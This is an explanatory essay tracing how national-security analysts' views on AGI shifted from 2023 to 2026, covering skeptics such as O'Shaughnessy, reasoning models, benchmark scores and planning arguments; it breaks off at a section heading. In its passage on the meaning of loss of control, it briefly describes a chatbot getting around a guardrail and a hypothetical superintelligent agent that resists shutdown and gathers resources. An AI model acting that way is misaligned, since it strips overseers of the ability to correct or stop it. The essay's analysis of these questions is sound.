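# How AI developments from 2023 to 2026 changed national-security analysts' views on AGI

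## The analysts, the terms and what counts as a changed view

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that would match or exceed human performance across most cognitive tasks. Definitions vary, and experts disagree about whether any system will meet them soon. For most of the term's history, computer scientists and futurists were the ones debating it. National-security analysts (the researchers, practitioners and former officials who work on defence, intelligence or foreign policy) mostly ignored it, and in 2023 many still dismissed it as hype. In December 2025, the U.S. Congress used a clause of the annual defence act (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*) to order the Pentagon to set up a committee under its deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose duties include preparing for AGI. By then many analysts were also planning for AGI, though others remained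 doubtful throughout.

### Who the analysts are

Most of the people in this debate work in or around Washington. RAND, a nonprofit research organisation that began as an Air Force project after the Second World War, has published the most on AGI. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) concentrate on defence and strategy, while the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace cover foreign policy more broadly. Political scientists also contribute through university centres such as Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania. Serving officials rarely publish personal forecasts, so the published views come largely from people outside government, many of whom used to work in it.

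Jim Mitre's career is fairly typical of the last group. He told a RAND interviewer that he left Wall Street after the attacks of 11 September 2001, co-founded a terrorism research organisation, held several posts in the Department of Defense and helped to establish its Chief Digital and AI Office. He now directs RAND's division for global and emerging risks. In the same interview, he said that technologists were "a little out of their depth" on national security and that security experts had not kept up with the technology.

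The two groups have since begun to publish together. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes contributions from James Fearon, a political scientist known for his work on why states go to war, and Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on its readiness for AGI. Mitre edited the series with Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania political scientist and former Pentagon official.

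An institution's name is a poor guide to what its people think. Perry World House worked with RAND on that volume and also published *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*. The essay mocks apocalyptic claims about AGI and calls one well-known scenario a "speculative smorgasbord" of security fears.

### The vocabulary

The term AGI entered the security literature earlier than most of its current users realise. Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) used it for AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could replace a human mind in almost any industrial or military operation, such as running a mine or planning a battle. The term later caught on independently of Gubrud's paper. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that his colleague Shane Legg suggested it for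 a book title, and that he himself learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

Later definitions differ. *AGI*, a short guide by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, collects several. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Researchers at Google DeepMind instead prefer a scale of five levels, and placed the chatbots of 2023 at the lowest, "Emerging". Other definitions depend only on an economic result, such as $100 billion in profits or world economic growth of 10% a year.

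Surveys of AI researchers suggest that the choice of term can matter a great deal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites a 2023 survey in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which sounds like a similar milestone, was 69 years later, in 2116.

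Many analysts accept a loose definition of AGI. On a podcast that RAND (2026) released in September, the political scientist Karl Mueller said that he and his co-author David Frelinger were "not particularly wedded to a specific definition", because most of their argument would hold for any AI of similar power. In section 1535, Congress defined "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI, although the committee must study which technologies could produce it. Planners can work without a precise definition, but disagreements become harder to interpret, since two people who argue about whether AGI is near may have different systems in mind.

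Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all domains, which is a much higher bar than AGI. Security writers do not always distinguish the two. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, treats them as synonyms, and a reader who applies its definition to a debate about human-level systems will think the other participants define AGI too loosely.

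A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, to work through a problem in many steps before it answers. An agent uses tools and takes a series of actions toward a goal with little human input. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by their ability to act directly on the systems they connect to. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Bengio and colleagues report estimates that such models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. That gap matters to anyone who hopes to keep a lead over China through export controls, which are United States limits on sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment.

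A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Sarma and colleagues cite METR's December 2025 estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, so the model would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. This does not mean that the model can work unsupervised for five hours, or that it does equally well on kinds of task that METR did not test.

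Loss of control has the least settled meaning of these terms. Broadly, it covers AI systems that act against their operators' intentions in ways the operators cannot reliably stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a narrower meaning, in which systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes an AI policy practitioner who said the term remained "poorly defined to date". It gives two examples that technically qualify, a chatbot that gets around a guardrail and a superintelligent agent that resists shutdown and gathers resources across the world. An analyst can therefore accept that loss of control in the broad sense has already happened and still consider the catastrophic version unlikely.

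### Five questions inside one view

Sarma and colleagues use the word "crux" for an empirical question where different answers lead to different forecasts. The term can also apply to policy, where a crux is any question whose answer, if it changed, would change a person's overall position. A view on AGI and national security depends on at least five such questions.

1. Is AGI technically credible at all?
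2. How soon might it come?
3. Would the first state to reach it gain a lead that its rivals could not close (a lasting first-mover advantage)?
4. Could humans lose control of it?
5. Should governments plan for it now?

The answers are less tightly linked than the public argument suggests. For example, an analyst can find AGI credible while doubting a forecast of its timing. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a widely read essay that forecast AGI by 2027. A critic in Lawfare, a national-security publication, found serious reasons to doubt the date but described none of the technical obstacles as "inherently unsolvable".

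Analysts can also take AGI seriously without believing that it would give one state a lasting advantage, and some have done so from the beginning. Gubrud thought it implausible that any nation would get far enough ahead in nanotechnology to disarm its rivals, and he held that advanced AI raised much the same dilemmas. He still expected an arms race, because each side would fear that the other might manage it. Frelinger and Mueller propose a national strategy for the transition to AGI, but they warn against treating the competition as a race that one state must win outright.

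Part of the dispute over advantage is about diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use across an economy or a military. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Mitre listed a sudden "wonder weapon" and a slower shift in national power as separate problems. The first rewards whoever develops the weapon first, while in the second the ability to adopt AGI at scale matters more than the breakthrough. Loss of control was another of his five problems. An analyst could worry about any one of these and dismiss the others.

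Planning has the weakest link to forecasting. When RAND's interviewer asked Mitre for the most plausible course of AI over the next five years, he said he did not know. He still wanted the government to prepare, because AGI was plausible and its consequences would be very large. This is conditional planning, which means preparing for AGI in case it arrives, without predicting whether or when it will. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises based on this principle, in which participants take an AGI-related crisis as given and work out a response under a simulated national security adviser. Defence planners likewise prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how probable it is.

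For these reasons, "AGI-concerned" and "AGI-skeptical" work better as labels for answers than for people. An AGI-concerned answer treats AGI as a near-term planning problem, while an AGI-skeptical answer doubts that AGI is near, coherent or important. Mueller would count as concerned on the question of planning and skeptical on the question of a winner-takes-all race.

An analyst can come to see AGI as more likely but dominance through AGI as less likely. Suppose that in 2023 an analyst puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at 5%, and the chance that such an AGI would give its first owner lasting dominance at 50%. The chance of AGI-based dominance is then 0.05 × 0.50, or 2.5%. By 2026 the analyst has raised the chance of AGI to 20%, but now thinks rivals would catch up quickly and has lowered the chance of dominance, given AGI, to 10%. The chance of AGI-based dominance is now 0.20 × 0.10, or 2%.

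This analyst has become more worried about how soon AGI will arrive, having quadrupled the estimate of its likelihood, but slightly less worried that a rival will use it to dominate the world. The largest increase is in the chance that AGI arrives and nobody gains lasting dominance, which rose from 2.5% in 2023 (0.05 × 0.50) to 18% in 2026 (0.20 × 0.90). The analyst therefore has good reason to spend more time on AGI and less on winning a race to it. A survey would find a large change in this analyst's views if it asked only about dates, but almost none if it asked only about dominance.

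### Evidence of a changed mind

The best evidence is a dated statement in which someone gives their old view, their new one and the reason for the change. AI forecasters routinely publish such statements. Kokotajlo (2026) published one in April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, with a reminder that his group had promised to update "in both directions". Security analysts are seldom so explicit. Even these statements are imperfect evidence, because people tend to tidy up their accounts of how their views changed, and find it easier to announce a change once the new view is respectable.

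The next method is to compare two texts by the same author. This does not depend on memory, but a change of audience or co-author can look like a change of belief. The use of language models in writing now also makes the comparison harder. They drafted most of the prose in the report by Sarma and colleagues, under human direction and with human checking. The authors stand behind the result, but a shift of tone between that report and their earlier work would be weak evidence that their views had changed.

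A repeated survey can detect a change of view across a whole group if the questions stay the same and the respondents are comparable. In the surveys of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues review, the median date for human-level machines moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023. They also report that different framings of a single definition can shift answers by 10 to 15 years. The change may well be real, since other forecasting methods point the same way, but a difference in wording could have produced one just as large. A single survey is weaker evidence still, because it shows the balance of opinion on one date but not the direction in which opinion is moving.

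A new programme shows that someone with a budget thought AGI worth studying, which is a change of agenda but not necessarily of belief. The staff may have held their views for years, or may have been hired to test the idea. Section 1535 requires a committee of senior officers to consider AGI every three months until the end of 2027, whether or not they believe in it.

A change of vocabulary is the weakest evidence of a changed view. "AGI" may replace "advanced AI" in a title because the author's view has changed, or because editors and funders have started to use the word. General recollections are only slightly better evidence. Mitre and Predd write in *On the Geopolitics of AGI* that a decade ago few people expected AGI in their lifetime, which is probably right but does not identify anyone who has since changed their mind.

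### Why causes are hard to separate

Even when an analyst's view has clearly changed, the cause may be unclear. The events that might have changed analysts' views came close together. Sarma and colleagues point out that four leading laboratories released major new models in the 25 days from 17 November to 11 December 2025. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released new models within minutes of each other. An analyst who published a more worried paper that spring could have been responding to any of these releases, to what the companies said about them, or to colleagues who had reacted first. Publication delays make the cause harder to identify, because a report may spend months in review and be revised to cover new events.

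Asking analysts directly what changed their views does not always identify a specific development. RAND's interviewer asked Mitre whether any one development had particularly caught his attention. He mentioned breakthroughs "almost on a monthly basis" but named no single event, and said he had been most struck by how inventive people were in finding uses for the technology. Sarma and colleagues also observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

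The share of analysts concerned about AGI can rise without anyone changing their mind, because new people join the field. In another invented example, 4 of a field's 20 analysts, or 20%, are concerned about AGI. Ten more people join, all of them already concerned, and the share rises to 14 of 30, or 47%. New arrivals may explain part of the real shift too. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI brings technologists, economists and outside experts together with strategists, and some of these people were thinking about AGI long before they wrote for a security audience.

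Funding can have a similar effect. The RAND centre behind the forecasting report paid for it from operating income and philanthropic gifts. RAND states that donors have no influence over findings, but funding can still affect which subjects researchers have time to study, and so how many papers on AGI appear in a year.

Older views can also be mistaken for new ones. Mitre argues that adoption matters more than invention, citing Horowitz's 2010 book on the spread of military power. An analyst who already held that view in 2010 and now applies it to AGI has not changed their view.

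## The case against AGI claims in 2023 and 2024

In September 2023, Matt O'Shaughnessy, a visiting fellow at the Carnegie Endowment with a background in machine learning, published *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*. He argued that claims of imminent superintelligence rested on several questionable assumptions, and that leaders did not seem to realise this. He wrote about superintelligence rather than AGI, but he also doubted that refining existing methods would ever reproduce the full breadth of human intelligence, so most of his argument applies to AGI as well. His commentary is a useful baseline for measuring how analysts' views later changed.

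O'Shaughnessy wrote because politicians had begun to take the idea seriously. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had referred to the threat of "superintelligent" AI, and President Biden had described an Oval Office discussion of whether AI could overtake human thinking. Dismissal was therefore not universal in 2023. Ben Zweibelson recalls in *Strong Artificial Intelligence* that until recently strategists and foreign-policy experts could laugh AI futurists out of the room. But he was writing in 2026 as a firm believer in AGI, and he does not say who laughed or when.

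### O'Shaughnessy's premises

Much of the urgency about superintelligence came from the expectation that AI systems would keep improving as developers gave them more data and computing power. O'Shaughnessy replied that the history of machine learning is full of short-lived trends and that nothing guaranteed this one would last. He cited a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company might not begin training its next model for "some time". O'Shaughnessy took this to mean that developers needed new technical breakthroughs before more data and computing power could keep delivering gains at the same pace. The remark is weak evidence for that, since a company might also delay training because it lacks chips or is busy selling its current model. His general point about trends is stronger, but it shows only that progress might stop.

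O'Shaughnessy also thought developers could run out of high-quality text on the internet, and that the trend might become unaffordable even if it remained technically possible. Developers had obtained computing power through deals with the largest cloud companies, and had changed their business models to spend hundreds of millions of dollars more on training. He doubted they could sustain these rising costs, especially if investors lost enthusiasm. This is partly a prediction about financial markets, so it could be wrong even if he was right about the technology.

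His third premise was about reliability. The systems of 2023 invented basic facts, gave erratic answers to simple prompts and could not cope with unfamiliar events. O'Shaughnessy expected gradual improvement, but he reported that many computer scientists thought "provably reliable" systems would require fundamentally new methods, which might never arrive. He offered self-driving cars as a warning, because huge investments in them had yet to pay off even as AI's performance on creative tasks was astonishing experts. He expected leadership and emotional intelligence to be harder still. But human workers are not provably reliable either, and a system that fell well short of that standard could still be useful to an army or dangerous in the hands of an enemy.

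O'Shaughnessy argued that humans remained central even in AI's most striking results. Scientific discoveries credited to AI, for example, were the work of scientists who had found ways to recast old problems in a form that AI could handle. He also saw AI as one more step in the decades-long growth in the role of mathematics and data in modern life. Word processors, search engines and social media had been disruptive too, and disputes about the values built into language models resembled earlier disputes about how social media platforms select content.

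The argument about a long digital transformation is the hardest to test. Almost any new technology resembles an older one in some respect, and O'Shaughnessy did not say how large a change would have to be to no longer count as evolutionary. The claim about human involvement is more specific, because observers can check who chose a problem, who did the work and who verified the answer.

### What he feared policymakers would do

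O'Shaughnessy's first worry was that hypothetical harms would divert attention from present ones. A government can in principle deal with both, but its time and political capital are limited. His example was the voluntary commitments that the White House had negotiated with leading AI developers, which applied only to models more powerful than any then in use. In his view, this largely excused the companies from responsibility for the unreliability and economic effects of the products they were already selling. He similarly criticised Altman for proposing licences for future models in his testimony to Congress while brushing off questions about privacy and copyright.

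He also feared that belief in superintelligence would justify measures with serious downsides. He thought the Biden administration's export controls on China had so far carefully balanced the benefit of slowing Chinese technology against the danger of worsening a great-power conflict. A belief that superintelligence was imminent could lead to more extreme controls. It could also justify requiring a government licence before training an advanced model, which would make it harder for small firms and open-source developers to compete.

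Finally, he worried that if AI became a national-security issue, decisions would move to bodies such as the National Security Council and the G7, where civil-rights groups and less powerful countries have little or no voice.

The objection to costly measures is strong if superintelligence is far off and much weaker if it is close, because the benefits of a strict control grow with the danger it addresses. The objection about excluded voices does not depend on when superintelligence arrives, and arguably becomes more serious as AI becomes more powerful. An analyst could therefore abandon O'Shaughnessy's technical premises and still keep some of his policy advice.

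He conceded at the end that evidence might one day show that superintelligence was "more than just science fiction". Until then, he wanted leaders to protect work on problems that would matter however AI developed. His view is a fair baseline because he did not claim that AGI was impossible and was open to new evidence.

### Other skeptics, other doubts

Some skeptics mainly doubted the pace of progress. In 2023, The National Interest's *Are We Due for an AI Winter?* urged the Pentagon to prepare for stagnation in AI. (An AI winter is a period when funding and progress dry up, as happened in the 1970s.) The author had given the same warning a year earlier and conceded that it might look "decidedly unfounded" after the rise of ChatGPT, but did not withdraw it. Instead, the author described the new systems as an acceleration in a "race to the ceiling" of what machine learning could do. This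 claim is difficult to refute because it treats every success as a step closer to the limit. The article also lists obstacles that are easier to check, including invented facts, unpredictable changes between versions of a model, vulnerability to attack and business models that fail to capture the technology's value. It also cites the Pentagon's AI chief, Craig Martell, who wanted "five nines" of correctness, or no more than one error in 100,000.

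Others objected to how analysts reached their conclusions. In *The pitfalls of impression-based tech policy analysis*, published in The Hill in early 2024, Vincent Carchidi of the Middle East Institute complained that colleagues were letting their personal impressions of chatbots become background assumptions. He criticised Paul Scharre of CNAS for leaning towards the view that larger and more varied datasets, including images and video, might produce more robust models. Carchidi noted that Sora, the text-to-video model OpenAI had just shown, invented objects and broke the laws of physics. He joked that human-like "general" intelligence was "always one model upgrade away". He cited O'Shaughnessy with approval, so the two pieces are not independent evidence of what analysts thought.

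The most developed argument about military use was *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, published in the Texas National Security Review in November 2023. It dismisses AGI in a single sentence as "still just science fiction" and concentrates on the AI that already existed. It starts from an economic model that divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Machine learning makes prediction easier, which makes good data and sound judgment more valuable. For example, a weather model can estimate the chance of rain, but deciding whether to carry an umbrella also requires a judgment about how much one minds getting wet.

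Commercial companies can often supply both, because they work with stable rules and large numbers of similar transactions. War offers neither, because wars are rare and differ from one another, enemies change their behaviour on purpose, and people on the same side disagree about what they are fighting for. The article examines eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell identified as favourable to machine learning, and finds that war complicates all of them. One condition is that what a system learns should not change quickly, so if AI speeds up war, as its advocates expect, it undermines a condition it needs in order to work.

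Much of this reasoning is older than ChatGPT. The article draws heavily on David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on President Reagan's missile-defence programme. Parnas argued that nobody could trust the programme's software, because nobody could test it under realistic conditions before a nuclear war. An important weakness of the article is that AGI, by the usual definition, would be able to exercise judgment, so arguing that prediction alone is not enough does little to establish what AGI could do. The author accepted that AI could be useful to armed forces in logistics, administration and intelligence, where problems are better defined.

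Some writers doubted that AI itself would be the source of the danger. In January 2024, Peter Levin argued in The Hill's *The Real Issue with Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the real hazard was bad human decisions that AI would speed up and amplify, not a "machine-derived calamity". Two months later, Edward Geist of RAND similarly called AI a potential "amplifier for human stupidity". He was one of five RAND researchers quoted in *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), an issue of RAND's newsletter. Benjamin Boudreaux feared a gradual erosion of institutions and human agency, and Jonathan Welburn feared greater inequality. Jeff Alstott worried that AI could give terrorists the knowledge to bring back smallpox. Nidhi Kalra worried more about climate change and nuclear war than about AI. In the newsletter's account, none of the five named a superhuman system escaping human control as the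 main risk, although RAND had started an initiative on AGI in December 2023.

Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology, raised a doubt about first-mover advantage rather than timing. *There's Nothing Hypothetical About Genius-Level AI*, a rebuttal of AGI skeptics by the campaign group Center for AI Policy, quotes him as calling it a "weird obsession" to think that reaching AGI first would give a country an edge.

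### What the skeptics' premises predicted

O'Shaughnessy gave no dates or thresholds for his premises, and the other skeptics were rarely more precise. Their arguments still imply predictions that later events could support or contradict.

1. **Progress slows.** Gains from more data and computing power shrink unless researchers find a new method. Several more years of rapid improvement from scale alone would contradict this. Rapid improvement from a new method would be ambiguous, because O'Shaughnessy said that breakthroughs would be necessary but doubted that anyone could count on them.
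2. **Costs bind.** Developers run short of good training data, or investors stop paying for larger training runs. Sustained growth in spending would count against this, as would a substitute for text from the internet.
3. **Unreliability persists.** Models continue to invent facts and fail in unfamiliar situations, often enough to keep them out of sensitive work. Strong results on problems that the developers could not have included in training would count against it, and so would the commercial success of self-driving cars.
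4. **Humans stay central.** People continue to frame the problems and direct the work behind the most impressive results. An AI system that carried out a long and valuable project with little human help would contradict this.
5. **Danger comes through people.** Serious harm results from misuse, error or poor decisions by humans. Real damage by a system acting against its operators' instructions would count against this, although investigators might still trace the cause to human carelessness.
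6. **War resists automation.** AI spreads through military offices and well-defined tasks faster than through command decisions. Evidence that commanders could rely on AI judgment in a fast-changing campaign would contradict this.

If one of these expectations proved wrong, the others could still be right. For instance, models could become far more capable but remain too unreliable for command decisions, and cheap training would not show that a machine can exercise judgment.

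### The reply that uncertainty was a reason to prepare

By late 2024, some people in Washington were much more confident that AGI was near. Aschenbrenner had published his forecast that year. In September, Senator Richard Blumenthal told a hearing that AGI was "here and now" and that the latest predictions put it one to three years away (Horowitz and Kahn 2025, in Foreign Affairs). But the best reply to the skeptics did not depend on such forecasts.

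O'Shaughnessy compared superintelligence to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, since nobody can prove in advance that either will or will not happen. He concluded that leaders should be wary of claims about AI, because they were less equipped to evaluate them than claims about Taiwan and because the AI market rewarded hype. But the comparison also supports planning for superintelligence in case it arrives, as defence planners already do for an invasion of Taiwan. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024, made a similar argument that society's response was too small given even the possibility of the rapid, transformative progress that many experts expected.

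Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers took a middle position in CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), published the following month. They distinguished existential risks, which could end civilisation or humanity, from catastrophic ones, which a state might survive but which would demand its highest level of response. They considered existential risks more speculative and further off, and judged that existing systems did not yet significantly change the catastrophic risk in any one domain, at least not obviously. Drexel and Withers saw this as an opportunity to act before governments and companies built AI into dangerous systems, though they too warned against fixating on worst cases.

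This reply is stronger when preparation costs less. Suppose AGI would cause a loss of 100 units if nobody prepared, and a measure would prevent half of that loss. If the measure costs 1 unit, it is worth taking when the chance of AGI is above 2%, because 0.02 × 50 = 1. If it costs 20 units, the chance must be above 40%. A planning exercise or a programme to test new models might resemble the cheap measure, while sweeping export controls or a licensing system might resemble the expensive one. An analyst who puts the chance of AGI at 10% should then support the exercise and oppose the licensing system, a position compatible with most of what O'Shaughnessy wrote.

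He could still object that even cheap measures use up officials' attention. That argument persisted into 2025, when Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* accepted that AI might match human intelligence and pose extreme risks, but still argued that society should address more urgent harms first. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, published the same month, drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. The warning about an AI winter shows that the same logic also supports preparing for stagnation. Its author argued that the Pentagon would be badly exposed if AI stagnated, without claiming that stagnation was certain, and recommended investing in alternatives to machine learning as a hedge.

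## Reasoning models and the argument that progress would stall

In *AI Timelines and National Security*, published in Lawfare, Trent Kannegieter (2024) doubted Aschenbrenner's 2027 date, and his objections were easier to check than most. He cited a median estimate that developers would run out of high-quality public text by 2028. He also argued that language models matched patterns and could not reason. His evidence included scores on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles that avoid language. The best model had scored 43% by July 2024, while people averaged 84%. He added that nobody knew how to stop models inventing facts, and he doubted that the training behind AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's champion Go program, would suit most other tasks, because few end in a clear win or loss.

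Six weeks after his article appeared, OpenAI released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model. Training by trial and error, as in AlphaGo, did work for language models, at least in mathematics and programming.

### How reasoning models work

An ordinary language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of mostly human writing, so it learns to imitate what people write. Reasoning models go through this stage too, which developers call pre-training. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explained the next stage for non-specialists in April 2025. As Toner wrote in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, it is conceptually simple:

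1. The developer gives the model a problem, such as a question from a mathematics competition.
2. The model writes a chain of thought, which is a series of intermediate steps leading to an answer.
3. A computer program checks the answer.
4. If the answer is right, the training algorithm makes similar chains of thought more likely in future. If it is wrong, the algorithm makes them less likely.

The developer then repeats this on a very large number of problems. Step 3 is why reasoning models are so good at mathematics and code. If people had to grade every attempt, the model would get only as many attempts as the developer could pay to have graded, and difficult problems need expensive graders. In these fields, a computer can compare a number with the known answer or run a piece of code to see whether it works, so computing power becomes the main limit on how long training can continue.

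OpenAI has not published its full training method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A first version learned almost entirely through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of these methods, simple rules rewarded it only for correct answers and the right format. This version reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the full version, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of worked examples in a conversational style, then used reinforcement learning. It next combined the best outputs with material on other subjects and trained the model to imitate the combined set. A final round of reinforcement learning aimed to make the model more helpful and less harmful.

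Reasoning models also use more computation when they answer a question. They can write a longer chain of thought, or attempt the same problem many times and submit the best attempt. If a model solves a certain kind of problem on 5% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts is right is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. But this helps only if there is a way to identify the right answer, because a random choice among the 100 would still be right only 5% of the time.

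OpenAI used this approach in December 2024, when its o3 model scored 88% on ARC. Toner reports that o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle and that OpenAI did not disclose how it chose among them. According to an account on Simon Willison's weblog, a single puzzle cost up to thousands of dollars.

### The data objection and the reliability objection

Reasoning models weakened the objection about running out of text more than any other. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 improved with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each answer, and that the limits on this approach "differ substantially" from those on pre-training. One reason is that the model trains on its own attempts, so the developer needs problems and a way to check answers, but not ever more human writing. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* argues that reinforcement learning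 also has much greater potential than imitation to take performance beyond human level.

The skeptics were partly right about the older method, scaling up pre-training. In her May 2025 talk *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, Toner said that its value did seem to be slowing a little, at a point where going further would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. She recalled that the Wall Street Journal reported OpenAI's disappointment with its larger models on the same day that the company announced o3.

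O'Shaughnessy had written in 2023 that progress would need new breakthroughs and that nobody could count on them. Whether o1 was one is debatable. Toner sees reasoning training as another of the small and medium-sized improvements that have driven AI for 10 to 15 years, and researchers had discussed the idea long before OpenAI made it work. If she is right, AI can keep advancing without the rare breakthroughs O'Shaughnessy thought it needed. His point about cost is better supported, since reinforcement learning and long answers both use computing power.

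Reasoning models did much less to answer the objection about reliability in unfamiliar settings. Kannegieter's point about rewards still applies wherever nobody can check the result quickly. Toner notes that a question can have a definite answer that is still hard to check. For example, someone has to run an experiment to find out whether a particular chemical reaction will produce a particular substance. A plan for a military campaign is even harder to check, because nobody can try it before the war.

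For tasks that cannot be checked automatically, developers can use one language model to grade another, but the grades may not measure what matters. They can also hope that skill in mathematics and code will spill over into other work. Toner saw some evidence of this, since habits such as noticing a mistake and starting again are useful almost anywhere. Her best guess was that developers would find automatic checks for only a small proportion of the tasks they cared about, and that spillover plus small, hand-made sets of examples would produce excellent results on many of the rest. She was unsure how far this would go, and noted that researchers cannot predict how well success on one task will spill over to another. In her experience, less technical people were far more skeptical about spillover, often partly because they did not know the evidence.

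### What happened to the scores

Scores on difficult tests rose quickly after o1. *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (Karnofsky, 2025) reported early gains on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (Kirgis, 2026) tracked results on SimpleBench, which tests common sense with questions such as how many ice cubes are left in a frying pan after three minutes. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, covered FrontierMath's hardest tier.

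| Test | Earlier score | Later score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 43% (July 2024) | 88% (o3, December 2024) | Kannegieter; Toner |
| FrontierMath | 2% (late 2024) | About 25% (by January 2025) | Karnofsky |
| SimpleBench | About half the human score of 75% (o1, late 2024) | Roughly human level (March 2026) | Kirgis |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | QbitAI |

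The two Tier 4 scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch AI, the research group that runs FrontierMath, published a corrected version in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and Tier 4 went from 50 problems to 43. Faulty problems may have held down the early score, but they cannot explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a perfect model would have scored 58%, far above the roughly 5% scored by the best model of July 2025.

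High scores have also made many older tests useless for comparing the best models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) described the usual benchmark design (text-only tasks, easy grading and problems that experts can solve in a few hours) as obsolete.

### Who moved, and in what words

In January 2025 the Carnegie Endowment, which had published O'Shaughnessy's commentary 16 months earlier, published an article by Holden Karnofsky with nearly the opposite message. Karnofsky argued that AI no longer had the "stable, well-understood limitations it used to". He wrote that until about a decade earlier, it was easy to name simple things that people could do and machines could not. One example was reading "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big" and saying what was too big. In a 2016 contest, the best programs barely beat chance on such sentences,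 but by 2022 a language model had passed the human score on a harder version of the test.

Later predictions were proved wrong sooner. The researchers who created a test of competition mathematics expected that human-level scores would need new breakthroughs, but scores rose sharply after only minor changes to existing methods. An economics professor bet in early 2023 that no AI would reliably get an A in his exam before 2029, and conceded three months later that GPT-4 had got one. Karnofsky concluded that governments faced many risks they could not yet observe but that might soon matter, and that it might be too late to act if they waited until they understood those risks well.

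Karnofsky and Kannegieter sometimes drew different conclusions from the same facts. Both described models that could name Tom Cruise's mother, or recall a similar fact, but could not reverse it and name her son. Kannegieter took this as a sign that models had not learned the underlying rule, while Karnofsky treated it as an odd weakness in systems whose apparent limits kept disappearing. Karnofsky's argument has a gap, because the failure of some predictions does not show that the remaining ones will fail. He also conceded that rapid progress on tests should be expected, because researchers tend to design tests that are neither easy nor out of reach for current systems.

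The article is weak evidence that anyone at Carnegie changed their mind. Karnofsky was a visiting scholar who had already written for Carnegie about preparing for future AI risks, and Carnegie takes no institutional positions. Much of his evidence also predates reasoning models, so he could have made his case without o1 and o3, although they strengthened it.

That spring, Toner (2025) argued in *"Long" Timelines to Advanced AI Have Gotten Crazy Short* that the forecasts of industry leaders and traditional skeptics now fell within a range of roughly 3 to 20 years. Toner recalled that before ChatGPT, expecting human-level AI within 10 or 20 years counted as having a "short" timeline. Skeptics at the time saw no evidence that AI would become very advanced in the next 30 years, and some dismissed the subject as science fiction. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* gives an example of what "long" had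 come to mean. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, had a median date of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

This matters for defence planning, since major weapons programmes also run for decades. An official who accepts even the longer forecasts cannot easily leave AGI to a successor. But Toner presented her essay as a description of how other people's forecasts had moved, not as an account of a change in her own views. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that the change was confined to people in technology circles. The reader wrote that a room of computational physicists had laughed two months earlier when someone asked whether AI could soon replace them.

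François Chollet, the AI researcher who created ARC, is from outside the security field but offers a clearer case of a skeptic responding to new evidence. He was well known for doubting language models, but Toner reports that he called o3's result a significant breakthrough. According to The Washington Times (2025), Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI told a conference that her team had spoken to senior American officials about the new method, including some at the National Security Council, before the company released its first reasoning model. Her account does not show what the officials thought of it.

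### The objections of 2025

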